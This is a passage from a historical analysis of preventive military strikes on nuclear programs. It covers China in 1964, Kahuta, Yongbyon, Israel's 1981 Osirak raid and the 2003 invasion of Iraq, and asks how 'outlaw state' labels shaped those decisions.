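On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They agreed it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear plants only if the United States and China were already fighting, and they wanted to approach Moscow once more. President Johnson approved. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. China exploded its device on 16 October, when the CIA's latest assessment still predicted a test within six to eight months.

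It is unclear how much Robert Johnson's work contributed to this. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked it and sent the president a short summary, but there is no evidence that the president read the full study of military action. Burr and Richelson give most weight to President Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China, which also made him limit the bombing of North Vietnam. He was also running for election as the peace candidate. Without the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to take the risks alone.

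Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack after China's nuclear test, according to a cable in Burr and Richelson's (2001) document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. President Johnson instead appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, to study how to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. The committee called for a treaty and left out proposals to strike China. China, which Kennedy had wanted to disarm, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty.

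### Gavin's comparison with the rogue states

The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, argues that Mao's China was "far more 'rogue' than Iraq, Iran, or North Korea". It had fought American troops, armed the Viet Cong, threatened Taiwan and attacked India. Domestic upheaval had killed millions, and Mao talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. China looked impossible to deter, but it built few nuclear weapons in the following decades, did not use them, and within about ten years was helping the United States against the Soviet Union.

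The comparison undermines the Bush administration's claim in 2002 that rogue leaders are hard to deter. Officials had said similar things about Mao and misjudged how he would behave. But China's caution does not prove that the next nuclear power will be cautious. The United States also did more than tolerate the Chinese bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the 1964 test did tempt other countries to build their own, and that Washington's efforts to stop them are largely why only India went on to acquire an arsenal in response.

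Gavin's explanation of American policy also gives the outlaw label a smaller role. He thinks Washington opposes new nuclear powers mainly because their weapons limit its freedom to act, and he points out that it put heavy pressure on France, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which it considered an outlaw. But it did not use force against them. He lists the Soviet Union in the 1940s, China in the 1960s and North Korea in the 1990s as countries that American leaders seriously considered attacking, and all three were adversaries.

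### Kahuta and Yongbyon

India considered bombing Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes a planned joint operation with Israel, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved and then called off at the last minute. Schneider (1995), in *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, presents it as an Israeli plan that India thwarted. An attack risked retaliation, because Pakistani officials were considering attacks on India's nuclear plants in 1984, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us". Pakistan was then an American partner in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so India could not expect Washington to treat Pakistan as an outlaw. That may have made condemnation more likely, though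 Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq was also condemned. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

By 1994 North Korea was on both Reagan's and Lake's lists of outlaw states, and the IAEA had found it in noncompliance. Defense Secretary William Perry, who had ordered up the strike plan for Yongbyon, later said that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". He was confident that precision bombs could destroy the site without spreading radiation. The administration held back because North Korea would probably have attacked South Korea, whose capital is within range of the North's artillery. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told President Clinton that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter went to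 Pyongyang in June and reopened negotiations. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, which promised North Korea reactors and fuel oil in return for a nuclear freeze. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Why cases without a strike matter

China and North Korea were hostile governments described as dangerous, but their nuclear programs were not bombed, so that reputation is not enough to bring on an attack. Someone who studied only the programs that were attacked could easily conclude that the reputation led to the bombing, because nearly all of those programs belonged to governments described the same way.

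Schneider, writing for the Pentagon's National Defense University, drew up eleven questions that American leaders should be able to answer yes to before striking. Only one is about the enemy's character, whether it is "undeterrable, violent, and a risk-taker". Most of the others are about practical matters, such as whether the targets are precisely located, surprise is possible and allies would be safe from retaliation. In 1963 Kennedy would probably have said yes to the question about character, but he could not have said yes to the one about targets.

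The label may still have helped put an attack on the agenda by raising alarm about the kind of state China was, though that alarm was not strong enough to carry an attack through. Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had analyzed it, and his officials then looked for ways to prevent it. The case for attacking became much weaker when Robert Johnson asked what China could do with the weapon. The records are not enough to separate the label's effect from that of plain hostility, because the United States had fought China and would have worried about its weapons whatever it called Mao.

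South Africa's nuclear program was not bombed, even though many governments condemned the country for apartheid. When the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test there in the 1970s, it asked the United States to help attack the enrichment plant. Fuhrmann reports that Washington did not respond positively. Moscow had responded in much the same way when the United States raised the possibility of attacking China's program in the 1960s.

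## The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun to run. Kennedy's officials had studied this kind of attack but never carried one out. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, the IAEA had reported no violation, and governments did not agree that Iraq was an outlaw state. The raid drew almost universal condemnation, though the American defense secretary thanked Israel for it ten years later.

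### The reactor and the routes to a bomb

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, traces Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971 and to fear of an Israeli arsenal. Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead offered a 70-megawatt research reactor of its Osiris type, hence the name Osirak, and a much smaller companion reactor. A reactor makes plutonium when spare neutrons strike uranium, and Osirak, whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water, had few to spare. But Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

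Iraq could have tried to get bomb material from the site in two ways. It could have taken the fuel, since France delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent, in 1980. It could also have bred plutonium by placing extra uranium in or around the core, then separated the plutonium chemically. The political scientist Richard Betts points out in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that Iraq had made no move to build the reprocessing plant needed to separate plutonium on a significant scale. Iraq did have Italian "hot cells", shielded laboratories that could have handled smaller amounts.

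Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year varied widely. Reiter gives figures of about 1 kilogram from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and a crude design needs more. The estimates differed partly because of assumptions about how boldly Iraq would cheat. The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms, but that Iraq could hardly build one without the IAEA or the French noticing.

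Under the contract, French technicians would stay at the reactor until 1989. IAEA inspectors would visit every two to four weeks and would probably have had cameras over the pool. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress after the raid that the inspections would not have worked, but critics replied that the agency had never assigned him to Iraq. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in late 1980, claiming war damage made the site unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

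France had also developed a substitute fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to only about 7 percent and could not be used in a bomb. Iraq refused it at first. Reiter thinks France would probably have insisted on it during the 1980s even without the raid, but that is a guess. His case is weaker for the years after 1989, when the French technicians could have gone home.

### Sabotage, an Iranian raid and Begin's decision

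Israel first tried to talk France out of the sale, then leaked stories to the press to embarrass it. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor cores in a warehouse on the French coast, where they were awaiting shipment. Three scientists working for the program were murdered in this period, but the project continued. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, treats both the explosions and the murders as Israel's work, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been behind the killings.

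Iran bombed the site before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, in the second week of the Iran–Iraq War, four Iranian Phantom jets on their way back from another target hit the research center. They damaged laboratories and cooling pipes but left the reactor almost unharmed. Iraq did not take the matter to the United Nations, and no international body condemned the attack.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an Israeli strike to his security cabinet two weeks later, on 14 October. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed, and they warned of political damage. According to one account of the meeting, Begin ended hours of argument by declaring that there would be no second Holocaust in his century, and nobody dared oppose him openly.

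The date of the attack depended on when the reactor would start running. After that, bombing Osirak could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Begin said that no Israeli government could then have considered a strike. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) later published a defense of the raid by Amos Yadlin, who had flown one of the F-16s and went on to head military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), Yadlin writes that a reactor is easy to attack while the evidence against it is thin, but that by the time other governments might accept an attack, it is too late to carry one out.

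The bombing lasted less than two minutes, and every aircraft returned. Yadlin writes that there were no casualties, but Reiter reports that the bombs killed a French technician.

### The Begin doctrine and Resolution 487

Israel had planned to say nothing, but Begin took responsibility for the raid. Yadlin suggests he did so because an election was close. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that "sources whose reliability is beyond any doubt" had shown the reactor was meant for atomic bombs, and that their target would be Israel. At a press conference two days after the raid, Begin predicted that Hussein would otherwise have had three to five bombs within four years. He also said, as The Jerusalem Post reported, that Israel would not allow "any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction turned against us", a policy now called the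 Begin doctrine.

The doctrine applies to an "enemy", whether or not that country has broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not signed. Yadlin's version applies it to countries that are hostile to Israel and call for its destruction. Begin did not need anyone else to agree that Iraq was an outlaw, because hostility to Israel was enough, and Iraq had sent tanks to fight Israel in 1973. These grounds were explicit, but a government outside the dispute had no particular reason to accept them.

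By the UN Security Council's standards, the attacker was the state breaking the rules. *Resolution 487* (1981), which all fifteen members supported on 19 June, condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It noted that Iraq had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found the safeguards satisfactorily applied. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear plants under safeguards "urgently". But the Council imposed no penalty, and Israel has never opened its Dimona reactor to the IAEA. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*, passed later that year, complained that Israel was refusing to comply.

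The United States voted for Resolution 487 but limited the consequences for Israel. Archival research described in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) found that President Reagan's officials were divided. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to punish Israel, which had used American aircraft in the raid. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", and his approach largely prevailed. Washington temporarily suspended deliveries of further F-16s. When the IAEA voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, the United States walked out of the agency and did not return until February 1983.

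The State Department's public explanation for the vote was also narrower than the resolution. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the department's spokesman told reporters that the American position was based mainly on the belief that Israel "did not exhaust all diplomatic means". By that reasoning, a similar raid might be acceptable once talks had failed.

### Striking a state without an agreed label

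In June 1981 Iraq's standing in Washington was ambiguous. It was still on the American list of terrorism sponsors and had no diplomatic relations with the United States, and most American efforts to court it came after the raid. Hussein's envoy, Nizar Hamdoun, later impressed congressmen by arguing that only Iraq stood between Israel and militant Iranians, according to The Washington Times (2000). But the raid already threatened American interests in the wider region. In an assessment of 1 July, the CIA (1981) warned that it had dealt a "hard blow" to Washington's ability to win Arab cooperation against the Soviet Union or bring Arab governments to negotiate with Israel.

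Foreign governments had no settled view of Iraq as an outlaw, so they judged the Israeli raid on the evidence about the reactor and on Iraq's treaty record, and Israel's case seemed weak on both. An outlaw label might not have changed their response. The UN and the IAEA never condemned Iraq for bombing Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr seven times between 1984 and 1988, when Iran was on Reagan's list of outlaw states. But they had not condemned Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980 either, although Iran was then holding American diplomats hostage. Both sets of attacks took place during the Iran-Iraq War, which explains the silence more simply than the target's reputation does. The Israeli raid was the only one of these attacks between countries that were not actively fighting.

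### Whether the raid kept Iraq from a bomb

Hussein did not have a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in August 1990 or when the American-led coalition attacked him the following January. Supporters give the raid much of the credit. Former prime minister Ehud Barak said it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, argued more modestly that any delay lasting until 1991 was enough, because inspections and sanctions then shut the program down.

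In 2004, Jeremy Tamsett gave the most detailed version of the supporters' case. He argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and turn to enriching uranium, which posed supply and engineering problems it never overcame. Reiter answers that Tamsett's estimate of Osirak's plutonium output, 25 kilograms a year, was far above the others, and that Iraq made real progress on enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to build others and plans for a thousand. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the program, expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

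Even at the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, a reactor that started in 1982 would have made 5 kilograms by about 1987 if nobody had noticed, so the critics cannot rely on its low output alone. Their case depends on the inspectors, the French technicians and France's control of the fuel, and it is fairly strong on those points. Reiter also argues that, even without detection, Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 if Israel had not bombed Osirak. In 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not fully solved problems such as shaping the explosives that compress the core, which they would have faced with either plutonium or enriched uranium.

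Betts thinks Iraq came much closer to a weapon. He writes that it was "very close" nine years after the raid and might have had one if Hussein had waited another year to invade Kuwait. If Betts is right, even a short delay could have mattered a great deal, as Pollack argues. That would not show that the raid caused a delay, however, and Betts finds no evidence that it did.

Israel destroyed the reactor, the part of the project that was hardest to use for a bomb, but the bomb-grade French uranium fuel stayed in Iraq under IAEA supervision. After the invasion of Kuwait, Hussein's scientists began a crash program to turn the fuel into a weapon, but the 1991 war interrupted them.

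### The larger, secret program

The critics also argue that the raid made Iraq try harder. Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. The amount of growth is more doubtful than the growth itself. Reiter took the figures from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose former co-author, Albright, came to think he exaggerated. Reiter also does not say whether the sums are annual or cumulative. Some of the growth may have come from the war with Iran, which had given Hussein a second reason to want a bomb.

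The fullest later study, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), finds that the raid had "mixed effects". The raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, as Tamsett had argued, but it also set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, that program brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon within ten years. Her account is more persuasive than either extreme because it allows for both a delay and a stronger effort. On her evidence, the raid delayed Iraq but created a greater danger later, which Israel was spared mainly because Hussein invaded Kuwait first. Yadlin partly concedes this, writing that the delay lasted longer than any technical estimate would have predicted because later events diverted Iraq's attention and resources.

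The Independent (2021) described a declassified State Department assessment that called the setback to Iraq's nuclear program temporary and suggested the raid might have done more harm than good. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA called the setback significant but thought it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

### What Iraqi sources can and cannot settle

Much of the newer evidence comes from Iraqi scientists' memoirs and interviews, and from records that American forces captured after 2003. These sources agree most closely about the months after the raid. Hussein took Jafar out of prison in September 1981 and put him to work on a bomb. Jafar recalled Hussein asking why Israel was allowed to have nuclear weapons "while we aren't," and saying that Iraq would need something to deter Israeli attacks. Jafar advised him to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.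 According to one account, he said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Iraq then let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while it built its enrichment plants elsewhere.

Sources conflict over whether Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons before the raid. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the program, said in a statement from the Institute for Public Accuracy that he had been certain the early work was peaceful, and that the bombing made him and his colleagues angry enough to work on weapons. Hamza claimed that Hussein had ordered a weapon in 1979, so Arms Control Wonk (2005), a nuclear policy blog, went too far in calling the scientists "unanimous" that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons program. In the captured records, which are harder to dismiss than memoirs, Hussein repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.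 Yet Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with Jafar and others describe a program in "drift" on the eve of the raid, without enough direction or resources to pursue such weapons.

Both accounts can be true, since a ruler may want a bomb for years without organizing an effort to build one. Begin was right that Hussein wanted a bomb but largely wrong about how much the reactor could help him get one. The scientists also had reason to slant their accounts, since their work on a dictator's weapon looks better if a foreign attack drove them to it. No memoir or tape can show what Hussein would have done after a few more years of failing to get plutonium from Osirak. He might have lost interest or started a secret program anyway, perhaps a few years later than he did.

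### From condemnation to precedent

American opinion of the raid changed when Iraq became an enemy. In 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thanked the pilots, and he later sent General David Ivry, who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981, a satellite photograph of the wrecked reactor. In the inscription, as Business Today (2026) quotes it, Cheney thanked him for work "which made our job much easier in Desert Storm". After that war, UN inspectors found a secret nuclear program. More officials seem to have taken it as proof that Hussein had been dangerous all along than as a reason to doubt that the raid had worked.

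Iraq's reputation had collapsed by then, although the evidence about Osirak had not become more favorable to Israel. Once Americans saw Hussein as an outlaw, they could judge the 1981 attack in that light. Robert Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, observes that the attack became "respectable" and suspects this made it easier for the United States and others to think about preventive force.

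Officials and strategists soon treated the raid as a model. Schneider listed it in 1995 among the precedents for American strikes on hostile weapons programs. Reiter found that confidence in the limited strikes that the Bush administration's 2002 strategy allowed rested largely on this one episode, and in 2004 American and Israeli officials cited its success while considering an attack on Iran. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the political scientist Gerald Steinberg wrote in *Israel's Begin Doctrine* that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had applied Begin's policy. Six months earlier, in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, Messmer (2024) had used the raid to warn against such an attack.

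Osirak was an unusually easy target because it was a single building above ground, with no radioactive core yet inside. Governments that feared similar strikes could see this, and Reiter names Iraq, North Korea and Iran among those that afterward dispersed and hid their nuclear plants.

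## The invasion of Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons they believed it was hiding. They found no stockpiles, and American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear program in 1991. The invaders overthrew the government and occupied the country, whereas Israel's 1981 strike had destroyed one building at Osirak. They could also cite Iraq's documented history of breaking its obligations and lying to inspectors about it, which Israel could not do in 1981.

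### What inspectors found and destroyed

The Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War and noted reports that Iraq had sought material for nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had to let inspectors eliminate its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Sanctions would continue until it did. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest.

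The IAEA found that Iraq had been close to succeeding in enriching uranium with large electromagnets and in running its first centrifuges, though it had made no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. By December 1998 the agency had removed all such material from Iraq and dismantled the means of making more. UNSCOM (1998) listed 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and all of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, among the things destroyed under its supervision. These inspections did far more damage to Iraq's programs than the Osirak raid had, although Iraq accepted them only because it had lost a war.

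Iraq concealed weapons from the start. In 1991 it declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept 85, and it declared no biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it admitted having kept some weapons but said it had destroyed them the previous summer. No inspector had watched the destruction, so nobody could confirm how much was gone. Iraq released far more about its centrifuges and bomb design only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programs, fled the country. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation of the war under Sir John Chilcot, UNSCOM complained that Iraq's disclosures "have never been complete". Litwak writes that Iraq became the "prototype 'rogue state'" because it had combined such weapons with an expansionist foreign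 policy.

By late 1998 Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff on 16 December because they expected an attack, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The bombing was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, but Iraq then kept them out for almost four years. During that time the IAEA studied satellite images, which it considered no substitute for on-site inspections. Outside governments still had the same reasons to distrust Iraq, but they now had less evidence about its weapons programs.

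### The claim that Iraq had the weapons

In 2002 and 2003, American and British leaders argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or soon would, that Hussein could not be deterred from using them, that he might give them to terrorists, and that waiting for certainty was too dangerous.

Much of the evidence for a revived nuclear program concerned two suspected purchases. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes, which American officials said were for centrifuges. Several governments had documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger, and President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Hussein had sought uranium in Africa. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council with intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited the tubes,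 though he admitted that experts disagreed about their purpose, and did not mention the uranium claim.

Inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for rockets, and its design papers, purchase records and committee minutes supported this. They also showed that engineers had repeatedly changed the required precision of the tubes because they were copying an imported rocket and their early attempts had gone badly. ElBaradei thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for use in centrifuges. His staff had also compared the Niger documents with genuine letters from that country's government and concluded that the documents were "not authentic". In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*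 (2003), the agency called them forgeries, but cautioned that this did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that the weapons program had revived.

The findings on chemical and biological weapons were less clear. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) said that inspectors looking for mobile weapons laboratories had found food-testing vehicles and seed-processing equipment. (The main source for the claim that the laboratories existed, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, later admitted making it up.) But Iraq still could not account for all its old anthrax and nerve agent, and its Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range. By 7 March, it had destroyed 34 of those missiles under UN supervision. Blix thought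 Iraq's cooperation had accelerated since late January, but he would not call it the immediate cooperation the Council had required.

Prime Minister Tony Blair made the nuclear claim with more certainty than British intelligence supported. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Joint Intelligence Committee consistently estimated that Iraq would need at least five years after sanctions ended to make enough material for a bomb. Iraq could build one in one or two years if it bought the material and other essential parts abroad, but there was no evidence that it had tried to. Yet in his foreword to a government dossier in September 2002, Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Hussein was continuing his efforts to develop nuclear weapons.

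### Deterrence, terrorists and time

In June 2002 Bush told cadets at West Point that containment could not work against "unbalanced dictators" who could fire weapons of mass destruction on missiles or secretly supply them to terrorists. A Cato Institute paper replied that no rogue state had ever used these weapons against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation, and that these states, unlike terrorists, have much to lose.

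Hussein's record largely fits that reply. Shortly before the 1991 war he authorized biological attacks on Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, but never ordered them. However, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged in *Regime Strategic Intent*, its account of Iraq's weapons programs, that he would have ordered them if his leadership had been in danger or the United States had used unconventional weapons first. An invasion to overthrow him would put his leadership in danger. British intelligence also expected that Iraq might respond to an attack with chemical or biological weapons. If Hussein had possessed the arsenal that Bush and Blair described, an invasion would have been the most likely way to make him use it.

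The third premise had a similar weakness. In November 2001 the Joint Intelligence Committee saw "no credible evidence" that Iraq had passed weapons technology to terrorists, and it thought practical cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda was unlikely because they distrusted each other. In February 2003 it warned that chemical and biological material might reach terrorists if the regime was about to collapse. Blair conceded to Parliament that the association between terrorists and dictators with such weapons was "loose", but said it was hardening. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who headed Britain's domestic security service, later called the idea that Hussein would eventually have brought terrorists and such weapons together "a hypothetical theory" that had not worried her service in the short or medium term.

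Bush argued against waiting, saying that final proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". But in January ElBaradei wanted only a few more months for inspections, as UN News' *Security Council meets behind closed doors to discuss situation in Iraq* (2003) reported. In March, Blix also estimated that the remaining work would take months.

A better argument for urgency was that the sanctions were failing. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had earned about $11 billion through illicit trade and kickbacks since the early 1990s, and that by the end of 1999 it was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. Blix attributed Iraq's cooperation partly to "strong outside pressure", and the United States could not keep an invasion force waiting in the Gulf indefinitely. These were good reasons to doubt that containment would last another decade, but weak reasons to attack in March, when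 the inspectors needed months more and Iraq, by the British estimate, was years from making its own bomb material. The Iraq Inquiry found that the US administration alone had determined the timing and that war "was not a last resort".

### Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441

In its 2002 strategy, the Bush administration had claimed a right to strike rogue states preemptively, but the main legal case for the war did not depend on that claim. The American and British governments said they were enforcing existing Security Council decisions. In Resolution 678, of November 1990, the Council had authorized states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to free it and to restore peace and security in the area. The two governments argued that Resolution 687 had only suspended this authorization, on condition that Iraq disarm. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, the Council unanimously declared Iraq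 in "material breach", offered it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The governments argued that Iraq then failed to cooperate fully, which brought the 1990 authorization back into force.

Critics replied that the Council had authorized a war to free Kuwait and restore peace, not a later war to overthrow the Iraqi government. Resolution 687 had left any further steps for the Council to decide. Resolution 1441 required inspectors to report Iraqi violations to the Council, which would then meet to consider them, and nothing in it authorized force. When the Council adopted it, the American ambassador said it contained no "automaticity", though he added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. Britain, the United States and Spain later sought a second resolution, then withdrew it on 17 March because they lacked the votes. The United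 States maintained that the second resolution had never been legally necessary.

Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, was uncertain until very late whether the invasion would be legal. On 7 March he advised Blair that there was "a reasonable case" for reviving the 1990 authorization of force, but that a court might well disagree and a second resolution would be safer. He also said Britain would need hard evidence of Iraqi noncompliance and that the inspectors' views would be "highly significant". By 13 March he had concluded that the balance of argument favored the war's legality. The next day his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq was in further breach, which left that judgment to the leader who wanted to enforce the resolutions. Blair's private secretary confirmed the breach on 15 March without referring to the inspectors, and the Iraq Inquiry could not establish what grounds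 Blair had relied on.

The inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it concluded that Britain had "undermined the authority of the Security Council" while claiming to uphold it. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the war illegal in 2004. Forty years earlier, Robert Johnson of the State Department had thought governments might support an attack on a country that flouted worldwide rules against nuclear weapons. In 2003 such rules existed and Iraq had broken them, but most of the Council still wanted inspections to continue.

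### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of well over a thousand people, to look for the weapons. In 2004 the group reported that it had found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart the nuclear program, and that Iraq's ability to do so had "progressively decayed" since 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had given up its biological program by 1996. It also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers, none of which had reached production. In 2005 an American presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

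The White House's *Global Message* (2004) emphasized a different part of the Survey Group's report, stating that Hussein had "retained the intent and capability for WMD". The group did find that he wanted to rebuild his WMD capability after sanctions ended, chiefly out of fear of Iran, though he had no written plan. Much of the evidence came from captured officials, some of whom only assumed that he would restart the nuclear program. The statement about capability was much too broad. The group thought Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, but its nuclear expertise had been declining. Hussein's intentions were a good reason to keep monitoring Iraq after sanctions ended, which the Security Council already planned to do.

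### How missing evidence came to count against Iraq

The Council had placed the burden of proof on Iraq in 1991, and in Resolution 1441 it demanded an accurate and complete account of every weapons program. That was reasonable, because Iraq had lied so often. British officials went further and treated weapons Iraq could not account for as weapons it probably had. They had estimated the missing quantities by extrapolating from UNSCOM's records, although nobody knew exactly what Iraq had possessed or destroyed. Iraq could not easily correct these estimates because it had destroyed weapons in secret and erased records of its biological program.

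The Iraq Inquiry traced the intelligence failure to an "ingrained belief" that Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and was concealing them. Officials attributed the inspectors' failure to find weapons to Iraq's skill at hiding them, and treated Iraq's denials as further deceit. Neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers examined the possibility that the weapons no longer existed.

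A hypothetical example shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks a search has a 50 percent chance of missing them. If the search finds nothing, the official should now be about 82 percent sure, and after a second, independent search finds nothing, about 69 percent sure. The figure should stay at 90 percent only if the inspectors had no chance of finding anything. It should fall fastest for a nuclear program, because uranium enrichment needs specialized equipment and can leave traces in air and water, whereas chemical shells can be moved by truck. The inspectors' evidence was therefore strongest about nuclear weapons, which were also the weapons that made waiting seem most dangerous.

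Iraq's reputation also affected which country the British government presented as the threat. In early 2002 officials were drafting a public paper on Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. British intelligence considered the other three more serious nuclear and missile concerns, since inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear facilities. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw read the draft in March and suggested putting Iraq first and giving it more space. He wrote that the paper needed to explain what made Iraq an "exceptional threat" and did not quite do so yet. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he decided on 18 March to publish a paper on Iraq before one on the others. Straw had some reason to treat Iraq differently, because it alone was defying a long series of disarmament resolutions. But he had settled on the conclusion before he had the evidence for it, as one would expect if the outlaw label reduced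 the need for proof.

Defenders of the war answer that Iraq's own conduct had made the suspicion reasonable. Blair told Parliament it was "palpably absurd" to believe that Hussein had voluntarily destroyed weapons he had spent years protecting. Robin Cook, who resigned from Blair's cabinet over the war, also thought Iraq probably still had battlefield chemical munitions and biological toxins. The Iraq Survey Group found that, right up to the invasion, Iraq knowingly gave the UN false information about its biological work. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, testified that Hussein wanted the world to think he had more than he did (PBS, 2004).

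This defense is convincing for the autumn of 2002, when nobody had inspected Iraq for almost four years, but much less so for March 2003. By then inspectors' own searches and document checks had raised doubts that did not depend on trusting Hussein. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Blix's report of 14 February might have prompted a formal review of the intelligence and that his report of 7 March certainly should have, but no review took place. On 17 March Bush made a final demand that Hussein leave the country within 48 hours, which no disclosure about weapons would have satisfied.

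### Libya and North Korea afterward

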